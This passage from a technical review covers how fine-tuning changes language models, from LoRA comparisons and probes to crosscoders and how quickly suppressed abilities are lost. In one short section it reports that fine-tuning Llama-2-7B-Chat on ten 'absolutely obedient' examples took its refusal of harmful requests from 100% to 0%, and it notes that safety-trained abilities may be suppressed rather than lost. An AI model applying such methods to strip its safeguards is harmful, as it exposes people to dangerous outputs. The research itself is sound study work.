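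*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning succeeded with as few as 13 trained numbers, using random projections. The models were already instruction-tuned. A model that already solves many problems gets useful rewards from the start, so the result is little evidence of how much a base model needs to change.

*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that learning collapses when training targets a model's "super weights", a few unusually large ones. It also argues that training any small set of individual weights must fall short, because 8,192 of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights cover only a few millionths of the space in which fine-tuning works. This second claim is too strong, since the random subspaces tested in 2020 covered an even smaller share and still reached 90% of full performance, and Panigrahi and colleagues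 came close to full fine-tuning by training about 8,500 well-chosen weights.

### When full fine-tuning earns its cost

LoRA mainly saves memory, and its saving in time is less certain. A training step on an N × N matrix W takes 3N² multiplications per token in full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6Nr with LoRA of rank r, because LoRA never computes the gradient for W. At N = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications. But Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA tended to be slower than full fine-tuning in standard software.

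For typical SFT, full fine-tuning uses more memory than LoRA but improves the model only slightly more. O'Neill and colleagues compared the two methods in 72 matched settings, and full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation loss in every one. But LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement while training between 3.1 and 12.6% as many weights. A developer who serves many tasks from one model would usually accept the slightly higher loss to save storage.

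Full fine-tuning is easier to justify for small encoders, where memory is rarely a problem. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained an encoder to recognise unsafe prompts, with 15 runs per method. Ten of the LoRA runs scored below the worst run of full fine-tuning. Part of LoRA's deficit came from the learning rate. At the rates fixed in advance, LoRA was 3.4 points below its best validation accuracy, and full fine-tuning was 0.2 points below its best.

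That sensitivity also weakens many published comparisons. LoRA's best learning rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning according to Thinking Machines, and about 33 times according to O'Neill and colleagues, so using the same rate for both puts one at a disadvantage. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tested ten versions of LoRA and found that their best scores were about the same when each used a suitable rate.

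The clearest case for training every weight is further pretraining on billions of tokens, where LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank tested. A second case is training one model on a series of tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next task. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than under full fine-tuning. Keeping a separate adapter for each task avoids this, but then no single set of weights can do all six tasks.

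## Checking what changed in the internal representations

To see how fine-tuning changed the way a model processes text, a developer can run the same text through the pretrained and fine-tuned models and compare the hidden states from every layer. The size and shape of the weight update reveal little about this. Probes test whether a property of the text is still readable from the hidden states, and similarity measures compare how the hidden states are arranged. Freezing or removing layers shows how many a task needs, and circuit analysis traces the parts of the network that produce an answer. These methods can give very different impressions of the same model.

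### Probes

Probes can predict task labels and properties of the text, such as a word's part of speech. The developer trains one probe on the pretrained model's frozen hidden states and another on the fine-tuned model's, then compares their scores.

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller BERT separately on MultiNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. They followed the original BERT recipe for MultiNLI and SQuAD, but the parsing model had a more elaborate classifier on top and trained for 20 epochs. The table lists the F1 of eight probes on the pretrained model, then the change in F1 for two baselines and the three fine-tuned models.

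| Property | Pretrained | Embeddings only | Random weights | MultiNLI | SQuAD | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −9.0 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Phrase type | 84.4 | −24.1 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Grammatical dependency | 95.5 | −15.6 | −18.2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Entity type | 96.2 | −6.6 | −10.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Semantic role (who did what) | 92.9 | −13.6 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
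| Coreference | 95.7 | −5.8 | −6.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Semantic proto-role | 84.6 | −6.6 | −12.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Relation between entities | 79.5 | −20.7 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

The largest drop in any score after fine-tuning is 2.9 points. Repeating a fine-tuning run changes a score by about 0.7 points, so most of the changes after fine-tuning on MultiNLI could be due to chance. Fine-tuning on parsing made phrase types easier to read from the model's representations and relations between entities harder to read. Merchant and colleagues conclude that none of the three tasks caused catastrophic forgetting of linguistic information.

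A structural probe learns a matrix B such that the squared length of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) matches the number of grammatical links between words i and j, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the model's vectors for those words. Fine-tuning on parsing improved this probe's results from about layer 5 upwards. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI or SQuAD lowered them slightly, mainly in the last layer.

Probe scores need a baseline because a probe can learn much of a task itself. BERT with random weights still scores 83.9 when probed for parts of speech, so only 14 points of the pretrained model's score come from pretraining. The score also doesn't show how difficult the property was to extract. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) therefore measured codelength, the number of bits needed to describe the probe and correct its mistakes. They applied it to BERT's pretraining, but it would work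 equally well for fine-tuning. If fine-tuning made a property harder to extract, the codelength would rise even if F1 stayed the same.

A good probe score also doesn't mean that the model uses the information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on neural networks' internal workings, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what researchers conclude from the mere presence of information. Merchant and colleagues point to models fine-tuned on MultiNLI as a likely example. Earlier work had found that these models often rely on shortcuts, such as how many words the two sentences share, but the probes show that grammatical structure is still available to them.

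### Comparing pairwise similarities

A probe can detect only the property it is trained to predict. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) need no labels. They measure how similar the hidden states of different texts are to one another within each model, then compare those similarities between models, so rotating all of one model's hidden states together does not change the result.

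Suppose a layer has hidden states of only two numbers. The first is positive for film reviews and negative for restaurant reviews, and the second is positive for favourable reviews and negative for unfavourable ones. Before fine-tuning, a favourable film review is at (2, 1), an unfavourable one at (2, −1), and the restaurant reviews are at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Fine-tuning on sentiment then multiplies the second number by four. The cosine between reviews with the same subject but opposite sentiment falls from 0.6 to −0.6, and the cosine between reviews with the same sentiment but different subjects rises from −0.6 to 0.6. The cosine between reviews that differ in both stays at −1.

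| Pair of reviews | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The two film reviews | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| The two restaurant reviews | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| The two favourable reviews | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| The two unfavourable reviews | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Favourable film, unfavourable restaurant | −1 | −1 |
| Unfavourable film, favourable restaurant | −1 | −1 |

RSA is the correlation between the two columns, here −0.04. By this measure, nothing remains of the original arrangement. CKA is

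CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y hold the hidden states before and after fine-tuning, one row per text, with the average subtracted from each column, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. In the example, CKA is 512/1,088, or 0.47. The cosine between each review's own hidden state before and after is 0.8. A linear probe could read both the subject and the sentiment of every review perfectly in either model. The same change can therefore look like anything from no loss at all to complete reorganisation, depending on the measure.

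Merchant and colleagues applied RSA to 5,000 tokens at a time, which gives about 12.5 million pairs of tokens. Because RSA also responds to differences that may not affect the model's behaviour, they repeated BERT's pretraining three times and averaged the results. They first compared the models on ordinary Wikipedia sentences. The MultiNLI model changed least, and its similarity to the pretrained model was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original through layer 7 and then diverged sharply, while the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

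The team, like Zhao and colleagues, attributes the larger changes near the top to shrinking gradients. But a hidden state near the top also reflects the changes in every layer below it, so differences can build up with depth even if all the layers' weights change equally. A layer-by-layer similarity curve is therefore a poor guide to where the weights changed.

### Freezing and removing layers

RSA shows where hidden states changed but not whether the task required those changes. Merchant and colleagues tested this by freezing the embeddings and the lowest layers and fine-tuning the rest. On MultiNLI, accuracy hardly fell until the freezing reached the last two layers. On SQuAD, it fell noticeably once three or fewer layers could change, and parsing got worse with even fewer layers frozen. The three tasks rank in the same order as with RSA.

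Lower layers might not need to change because the upper ones already contain useful features. To separate these effects, the team removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest. They report that accuracy comparable to the full model's took only three layers on MultiNLI and five on SQuAD, although their chart's caption puts both nearer six. Parsing needed more layers. They infer that relatively shallow processing is enough for most MultiNLI examples, even though inference can be very difficult in general.

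The parsing result is puzzling because probes find plenty of grammatical information in BERT before fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a whole tree takes many layers of processing, but leave the question open. The parsing model's different classifier and longer training may also have contributed.

Fine-tuning also changed the models' hidden states much more on sentence pairs from MultiNLI and on questions and passages from SQuAD than on Wikipedia sentences. It made little difference whether the models had seen the examples in training. A developer who checks only general text, which is where the similarity of 0.84 was measured, may therefore underestimate what fine-tuning changed. Based on all these results, Merchant and colleagues call fine-tuning a "conservative process".

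### How labels move apart

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, studied how examples with different labels are arranged in the representation space. Their method groups hidden states into non-overlapping clusters that each contain a single label. If there are as many clusters as labels, a linear classifier can separate the labels. If there are more, the examples of at least one label are split across separate regions.

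In the smallest BERT, with two layers and 4.4 million weights, fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging reduced the number of clusters from 3,936 to 20. On a question-classification task with 50 labels, the number of clusters fell from 399 to 51 and accuracy rose from 68.1% to 84.0%. In the 110-million-weight BERT, the labels of four of the five tasks were already separable before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still moved the labels further apart, although neither the loss nor the optimizer explicitly required it.

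Larger gaps between labels should make it easier to classify new examples correctly. If so, fine-tuning on a task that pulls a set of labels together should make those labels harder to tell apart. Zhou and Srikumar tested this with 40 labels for the functions of English prepositions. They fine-tuned BERT on predicting these labels, on a similar preposition task, or on part-of-speech tagging. They then froze the model and trained a probe to predict preposition function.

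| Fine-tuned on | Labels further from their nearest neighbour | Labels closer | Average change in distance | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | – | 87.8 |
| Preposition function | 40 | 0 | +5.29 | 89.6 |
| A similar preposition task | 27 | 13 | +1.02 | 88.5 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0 | 40 | −1.68 | 83.2 |

Part-of-speech tagging gives every preposition the same label, so training encourages the model to represent prepositions similarly. The resulting loss of 4.5 points in probe accuracy is larger than any in the earlier study of MultiNLI, SQuAD and parsing. The 40 labels were still separable, but they lay closer together, and the probe made more mistakes on new examples. Whether fine-tuning preserves a property therefore depends partly on whether the new task conflicts with it.

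The overall layout of the labels changed less. Even in the higher layers, the distances between labels before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5. Zhou and Srikumar describe this as surprisingly high, but a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the distances. In the lower layers, the labels moved only a short way and mostly in the same few directions, so the distances between them hardly grew.

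Fine-tuning also made the geometry of the training and test data less similar. For a four-layer BERT on preposition function, the correlation between the training and test distances fell from 0.82 to 0.44, and accuracy dropped from 86.3% to 85.1%. This was the only experiment in which fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the task the model was tuned for, so there is too little evidence to conclude that the divergence caused the drop.

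### When the geometry changes sharply

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, May 2026) suggests that fine-tuning is less conservative. Griffiths and Musolesi pretrained four small decoders on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them to answer questions about who did what to whom, such as "Who took a walk?" for the sentence "The dog took a long walk in the park". The table gives F1 for full fine-tuning and for models whose transformer layers stayed frozen, with pretrained or random weights.

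| Weights in the layers | Random, frozen | Pretrained, frozen | Pretrained, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

In the largest model, full fine-tuning scores 39.7 points higher than random layers, and frozen pretrained layers provide 18.6 of those points. This somewhat overstates what the layers learned in pretraining, because the token embeddings could still adapt to the task. When Griffiths and Musolesi froze every token embedding except the separator's, the advantage of pretrained over random layers shrank to 3.6 points in the largest model and 2.7 in the next largest, and was not distinguishable from zero in the two smallest. Probes on individual layers, without adapting the model, reached an F1 of 10 to 26. So some information about semantic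 roles was present before fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning made it far more usable.

Griffiths and Musolesi report that full fine-tuning also substantially reorganised the hidden states. In the deeper layers, CKA with the pretrained model fell to between 0.25 and 0.49, while the early layers stayed stable.

The result for the small decoders does not contradict the 2020 finding. A CKA of 0.25 and an RSA of 0.84 are not on a common scale, as the example of the four reviews shows. The texts also differed, since the CKA figures come from 500 examples of the fine-tuning task and the 0.84 comes from Wikipedia. The closest match among the 2020 tasks is SQuAD, which also asks for an answer span and changed BERT more than MultiNLI did. The models also differed greatly. BERT learned from more than three billion words and the small decoders from 103 million tokens, so the decoders' deeper layers may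 have had less worth preserving. "Conservative" mainly describes the information that survives, while "reorganised" describes how the hidden states are arranged. In the four reviews, all the information survives although CKA falls to 0.47.

### An existing circuit gets stronger

A circuit is a small set of components, such as attention heads, that together carry out a task. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how Llama-7B tracks objects. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and ends with something like "Box F contains the", and the model must name the right object.

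To find the circuit, the team replaced the signal passing from one attention head to another with the corresponding signal from a prompt about different boxes and objects, then measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They found 72 heads in four groups. One group gathers information from the sentence about each box, a second detects the position of the right object, a third passes that position to the end of the prompt, and a fourth uses it to fetch the object. When the team replaced the position signal with one from a prompt whose answer was the third object, the model output the third object in the original prompt. The heads therefore carry the object's position rather than its name or the letter on its box.

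Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 attention heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, replacing the output of each of the remaining heads with its average output. Random guessing would give 14% accuracy.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | The 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
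| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, full fine-tuning | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. When the team ran a new search for circuits in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads that included most of the original 72 and did the same jobs. Copying the outputs of the object-fetching heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. This works only if both models encode information in compatible ways, which is probably more likely when they share starting weights. In Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' experiments, BERT models trained on different data from the same random initial weights resembled each other more than models trained on the same data from different initial weights.

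These results fit the conclusion that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism, but the original circuit accounts for only part of the improvement. Full fine-tuning on arithmetic raised accuracy by 16 points, and the original 72 heads alone can supply only six of them. The rest depends on other heads that perform the same functions but that Llama-7B's own circuit did not need. Llama-7B could already do the task two times out of three before fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot show what happens when fine-tuning teaches something the pretrained model could not do. Prakash and colleagues say that more tasks and models are needed to establish whether this pattern is typical.

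### Features before and after fine-tuning

Circuit analysis takes a great deal of work for each task. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows a broader comparison. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few of them,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where most of the activations fⱼ are zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and many latents respond to a recognisable feature of the text, such as computer code or an apology.

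*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) applied existing SAEs to an already instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B before and after full fine-tuning on 2,000 examples of each of three tasks. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after fine-tuning, and the same measure for the SAE activations.

| Task | Measure | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
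|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Hidden states | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| MultiNLI | SAE activations | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | Hidden states | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| GSM8K | SAE activations | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | Hidden states | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| Refusing harmful requests | SAE activations | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |

The two measures give different results for the same model on the same text. The hidden states changed more than a cosine of 0.96 suggests, since two vectors of equal length with that cosine differ by 28% of their length. The SAE figures may exaggerate the change, because a latent is exactly zero below a threshold and a small shift can switch it on or off. The SAE also learned its dictionary from the original model, so it may describe the new hidden states poorly. A comparison with random changes of the same size would show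 how much of the drop is specific to fine-tuning.

Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated features. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, a task without any code, 40% of the most affected latents in layer 22 were code-related, but that is only four latents out of ten. Another claim, that safety training changes early layers unusually strongly, is based on 30 affected latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. The method collects ten latents for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so these counts represent only three flagged directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22.

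Training a separate SAE for each model creates a different problem, because SAEs can learn different features even from the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random seed shared just 30% of their features. Nadipalli (2025), in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, used separate SAEs for BERT before and after fine-tuning. In layer 3, the leading latents shifted from function words to film terms such as "plot" and "director", although the average hidden states in the early layers were almost identical before and after fine-tuning. Differences between the SAEs may account for some of that shift.

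### Crosscoders and apparently new features

A crosscoder avoids separate dictionaries by learning one for both models. Each latent has a single activation but two directions, one for the pretrained model and one for the fine-tuned model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compares their lengths with the ratio

Rⱼ = ‖dⱼ(base)‖ / (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(fine-tuned)‖).

A value near 0.5 means the two models share the feature, a value near 1 means only the base model has it, and a value near 0 means it appears only after fine-tuning.

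Many of these apparently new features are artefacts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most failed a closer test. The standard training penalty for a latent is its activation times the sum of the lengths of its two directions, one for each model. For a feature with activation 1 and length 1 in both models, one shared latent has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate latents, one for each model, also have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty does not favour the shared one. If a feature is merely weaker in the base model, the penalty can shrink its base direction to zero.

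To detect such cases, Minder and colleagues calculated how strongly each supposedly new latent was present in the base model's hidden states. They also trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising their lengths. Because two separate latents now counted twice as much as one, most of the remaining chat-only latents passed the test. Some responded to harmful requests, false statements by the user or questions about the model's own experiences, and about 40% of them were active mainly on the control tokens of the chat template.

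The chat-only latents also affected the output. The team added selected latents to the base model's hidden states and ran the result through the upper layers of the chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of each reply, the more chat-specific half of the latents closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the other half closed only 6%. But over whole replies, the part of the hidden states that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured.

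Crosscoders can also err in the other direction, by missing new features. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so the improved crosscoder would favor it over a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. The size of the dictionary also matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a test with artificial data in which model-specific latents were active unusually often when the dictionary was small. This pattern disappeared when the dictionary was larger and there were fewer features to represent.

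### How much is reuse

The evidence for reuse is strongest where the pretrained model already had the ability or the information, as with entity tracking and much of grammar. Crosscoders also provide some direct examples. In the standard crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one base-only and one chat-only, with nearly the same direction. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mainly in different contexts, so the chat model appears to use an old feature in new places.

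Training a model to reason at length may also involve ordinary features. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned for reasoning and broke the differences in their feed-forward computation into features. About 48% of these looked like features of any language model. Reasoning features had a relatively larger effect on answer length, and language and subject-matter features on accuracy. The method shows on which inputs the computation changed, but not whether the underlying representation existed before fine-tuning.

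*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) objects that crosscoders assume the difference between two models consists of linear features. It proposes rebuilding the fine-tuned model's behaviour from the base model and a set of interpretable components, then measuring how much of the performance is recovered. Recovering most of it would suggest that the fine-tuned model reuses abilities the base model already had, while recovering little could mean either that the fine-tuned model learned something new or that the chosen components were inadequate.

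The evidence that fine-tuning creates entirely new features is weaker, partly because current tools can't establish that a feature is new. One of the best candidates is a latent in Gemma's chat model that activates on questions about the model's own feelings. Its activation reached 57 for "When were you scared?" and only 16 for "When are people scared?" Fine-tuning may have created this feature, or it may have applied to the assistant a direction that the base model already used for characters in dialogue. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different contexts. One way to find out would be to search for the same direction while the base model processes fiction or interviews.

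## Telling lost abilities from suppressed ones

A fine-tuned model that scores lower on an old task may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but no longer show it. For example, a model fine-tuned only on English text may stop writing French but still make good use of a French passage in its input. A developer can restore a suppressed ability with little training, but rebuilding a lost one takes much longer. The difference also matters when a developer fine-tunes a model to remove an ability, such as answering dangerous requests, because a suppressed ability can return.

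### Three tests

Linear probes can show that the information an ability needs is still in the hidden states, though not that the model can use it.

Changing the prompt tests the behaviour directly. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites 2023 work by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan in which a different prompt restored abilities that a model seemed to have lost. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) summarises Kotha and colleagues' explanation: the fine-tuned model misidentifies which of its many tasks the prompt calls for, and a well-chosen prompt corrects the mistake.

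A developer can also retrain the model briefly on the old task and see how fast the ability returns. The retraining examples must not contain the test answers, and the developer needs to compare the result with that of a model that never had the ability, since any model can learn an easy skill quickly.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. Next, they retrained the model for one epoch on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when retraining started from early fine-tuning checkpoints, and to 96% when it started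 from the end of fine-tuning. The retraining data did not contain the answers for the tested half, so those facts must have survived in the weights.

The same team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant. Its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning on ten refusals brought it back to about 99%. This recovery is weaker evidence that the ability survived, because ten refusals might teach almost any chat model to refuse.

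Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, looked for what hides the old ability. They pretrained small transformers to count letters in artificial strings, mostly the letter *a*, and fine-tuned them to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could keep counting *a* and add one. The team calls such a small addition a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the counting of *a*, and a linear probe could still read the old count. A learning rate ten times higher did more damage to the old ability.

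They also pretrained models to write short stories and fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. One of these models and a control that had never seen twists each put a twist in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training on twists, the fine-tuned model used them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the rates were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The fine-tuned model had therefore kept something that helped it relearn twists, but this was visible only when retraining was short.

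### Fast suppression and slow loss

These experiments show that an ability can outlast the behaviour, but they don't show for how long. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured both the ability and the behaviour over fine-tuning runs of up to ten million steps. Their training text came from an artificial grammar that builds each sequence of 16 tokens as a tree with four levels of rules. In the main experiment, each of 24 symbols could expand into any of six pairs of lower-level symbols. The six pairs are synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. The team pretrained four-layer decoders with 12.6 million weights on the full grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six pairs for each symbol and no new rules.

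The deleted pairs' share of the generated rules soon fell from one half to nearly zero, first at the lowest level of the tree and last at the top. To see whether the models still recognised the deleted pairs, the team replaced a permitted pair in the input with a deleted synonym and compared the hidden states used to predict the last token. These states stayed almost identical for orders of magnitude more steps than the models took to stop producing the deleted pairs.

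A prediction test showed that the models also used this information. The earlier part of each sequence contained deleted pairs, but the correct last token followed the permitted rules. The loss stayed close to the lowest possible value long after the models had stopped writing deleted pairs themselves. It rose only when the hidden states for deleted and permitted synonyms began to separate.

Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by the way Adam moves the weights. As in the earlier hand estimates, a weight travels about ηt in t steps if its gradient keeps the same sign, but only about η√t if the sign varies at random. Suppose that suppression requires a distance d in a consistent direction, and that damage to the representation requires a distance D through noise. The times are then

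t(suppression) ≈ d/η and t(loss) ≈ (D/η)².

Halving the learning rate should therefore double the time to suppression and quadruple the time to loss.

The team tested this with learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The theory predicts that, across this range, the time to suppression differs tenfold and the time to loss a hundredfold. The curves for generating deleted pairs coincided when plotted against ηt, and those for the representations did so when plotted against η²t. When the two scales were swapped, the curves no longer coincided. Late in training, the distance from the pretrained weights also grew roughly in proportion to √t.

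Another possible cause of the slow decay is that training keeps pushing down the probability of the deleted pairs long after the model has stopped using them. To test this, the team changed the training loss to ignore any wrong token whose score was more than 8 below the highest, a gap that makes the token about 3,000 times less likely than the top choice. Suppression then levelled off at a low rate, but the representations still decayed on the same curve, which supports noise as the cause.

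Two ways of constraining the weights changed the slow process and left the fast one alone. Weight decay shrinks every weight towards zero, and the alternative pulls it towards its pretrained value θ₀:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ and θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ),

where λ sets the strength. Each takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to have its full effect. When that time was shorter than the natural time to loss, weight decay made the representations disappear sooner. A strong enough pull towards θ₀ preserved them for the whole run, yet the models still stopped producing the deleted pairs. Suppression evidently needs only a small move away from the pretrained weights.

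The theory of the fast stage is less complete. The measured time to suppress a rule at level ℓ grows as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of pairs kept for each symbol. With k = 3, a rule at the top level takes about five times as long to suppress as one at the bottom. Luo and colleagues derive the same scaling from the size of the first gradient step, but their assumptions hold only for the lowest level. A linearised copy of the network also matched the original network only at that level. The scaling at higher levels therefore remains unexplained.

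The experiment also shows that an ability may remain even if a new prompt fails to bring the behaviour back. When the team prompted a fine-tuned network with the first half of a sequence that contained deleted pairs, it completed the sequence almost entirely with permitted ones, although it had interpreted the deleted pairs correctly.

An ability can be slow to relearn even when it is only suppressed. The time needed to relearn the deleted rules began to rise while a linear probe could still decode the hidden symbols almost perfectly, because training had to reverse suppression that kept getting stronger. Before the slow loss began, the networks relearned the upper three levels faster than a randomly initialised network learned them, but most of that advantage later disappeared. These relearning times come from a single pretrained network.

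### English, French and computer code

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-weight decoder. They pretrained it for 100,000 steps on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, about half of them machine-translated. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100 of fine-tuning, the model had almost stopped writing French, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about 100 steps, or some three million tokens.

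Several measurements support that turning point. The team compared the model's hidden states for French sentences with those for the same sentences with their words shuffled. After about 100 steps the two became much more alike, a sign that the model was losing the ability to represent French word order. At about the same time, its loss on English text that followed a French passage began to rise. When the team resumed bilingual training from step 100, the model recovered French almost immediately. When they resumed it from step 1,000 or later, relearning French took nearly as long as learning it took a model pretrained only on English.

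Fine-tuning on French alone gave similar results, as did a model trained on English and Turkish, which share less grammar. But the gap between suppression and loss was much shorter than for grammar. A developer who fine-tunes a small model on one language for a few thousand steps could pass both the point where an ability is suppressed and the point where it is lost.

The evidence from larger pretrained models is weaker. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on Python files rewritten to use a single style of indentation or string formatting. They report a similar separation only "in limited cases". All these main experiments also narrow the range of training text without teaching the model anything new. When the team replaced one level of the grammar with new rules, the networks reverted to the simpler patterns below that level and slowly relearned the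 rest.

### Forgetting that reverses during training

Learning new facts can cause a different kind of temporary forgetting. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on facts about invented people, each paired at random with real companies, cities, countries and languages. They tracked the model's recall of old facts whose answers shared no first token with any of the new answers. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. The model never saw the old facts during this training, so the facts it recovered had survived the collapse.

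The proposed cause is a push that all the new facts share. Early training moves the hidden states for every fact, old and new, towards the region of the new answers. Normalisation then rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, so a growing shared part shrinks the part that identifies the individual fact. If the shared part has length s and the individual part length σ, the individual part after rescaling is proportional to

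σ/√(s² + σ²).

This falls from 1 to about 0.32 as s grows from zero to 3σ. Once the model has to distinguish the new facts from each other, the large shared part interferes, and training shrinks it again.

If the theory is right, the shared push should appear as the strongest singular direction of each weight update. Subtracting that direction from the update of every matrix in the transformer layers brought back most of the old facts, while subtracting a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The edit somewhat reduced recall of the new facts, but at equal accuracy on those, the edited model still recalled more of the old ones.

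The old facts did not recover by themselves when the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers. The kind of product is a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shared push stays useful and training never removes it. The same edit also restored most of the old facts here. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

Unlike Luo and colleagues, they attribute the final, slow decline to interference rather than random noise, with each old fact drifting towards the answers of the new facts that most resemble it. The two explanations are compatible because the main grammar experiments contained no new associations that could interfere.

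### Fragility after long pretraining

How much a model forgets also depends on its pretraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to three trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the three-trillion-token checkpoint scored about 2 to 3% lower on several benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and was roughly level with the one from 1.5 trillion. The team call this effect catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in a model with seven billion weights pretrained on up to three trillion tokens.

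To find the cause, they pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise harmed models more the longer they had been pretrained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Past a certain point, this added fragility outweighs what the model learns from more pretraining.

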